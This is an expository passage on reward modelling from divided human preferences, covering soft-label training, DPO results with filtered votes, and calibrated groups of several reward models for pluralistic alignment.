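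Gooding and Mansoor trained a small summariser by reinforcement learning against each of their four reward models and measured how much its wording overlapped with reference summaries. The reward model trained on pairs with a range of agreement led to the highest scores before overfitting began, and the one trained on low-agreement pairs led to the lowest. High-agreement pairs had produced a good reward model, but the summariser trained against it didn't improve at all on two of the three overlap measures. Overlap is a crude measure of quality, since a good summary can use different words from the reference.

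Gains in the reward model can also disappear in later training. Wang and colleagues used their plain, margin and weighted losses in DPO. The weighted loss had improved the reward model by 1.2 points, but on Arena Hard, a test of difficult chat requests, the three DPO systems scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with error margins of about 3 points. All three scored slightly below the starting model's 55.7, although they improved on two other tests. The researchers didn't train a system on the unfiltered votes, so their results can't show whether discarding disagreement helps or harms the final answers.

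### Several reward models

If one rewriter ends up following the majority, a developer can train several. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, look for a small group of reward models whose votes divide as the raters do. Each model j has a weight α(j), and the weights add up to 1:

predicted share for A = total weight of the models that score A above B

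A group of reward models is perfectly calibrated if, on every pair, the weighted share of models that score A higher equals the share of raters who prefer A. For example, four equally weighted models match a 3–1 vote for A if three score A higher and one scores B higher.

Finding a perfectly calibrated group of models is computationally intractable in general, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a small group can come close. Their practical method adds one model at a time, and the first learns from the soft labels. Suppose 0.75 of the votes are for A and the first model favours A. The predicted share is then 1, so the error is −0.25. The second model trains on that error, which pushes it towards B. The method then recalculates each model's weight in the group to fit the votes as well as possible.

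The researchers trained groups of eight reward models on four datasets, one of which contained 3,217 pairs of Reddit summaries with an average of 7.6 raters each. They compared the predicted split among raters with the actual split on new prompts, giving divided pairs the same weight as agreed ones. Groups of two to four models already had a lower squared error than any single reward model could achieve, and the improvement leveled off at about six models.

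That comparison treats a single reward model as predicting a unanimous vote, so its squared error on a 3–1 vote is at least 0.0625 (0.25²). But a Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of 1.10 predicts a 75% share, which matches the vote. The result therefore doesn't show that several models predict votes better than one model trained on soft labels. The argument for using several models is that, in the next stage of training, a single reward usually produces one dominant kind of rewrite.

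Halpern and colleagues had each reward model rank 100 outputs for each of 50 prompts and checked how much the rankings differed, but they didn't train that next stage. Rankings differed less among the models for summaries than among those for the other datasets. Reward models may also differ less on rewrites of the same source than on answers to open questions in chat, which would make extra reward models less worthwhile.

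With separate rewriters, a system could show the user both notices, choose one for a known reader, or pick at random in proportion to the weights. Choosing by reader is the most useful option for the office, because the client could receive the formal notice and Ana's team the complete one. But without the raters' identities, a developer can't tell which preferences belong to the same person. If the raters split 3–1 over formality on one pair and 3–1 over brevity on another, one person may have dissented both times, or two people once each. A reward model in the group could then learn a combination of tastes that no actual reader has. Storing an anonymous code for each rater would at least let the developer check whether anyone votes that way.
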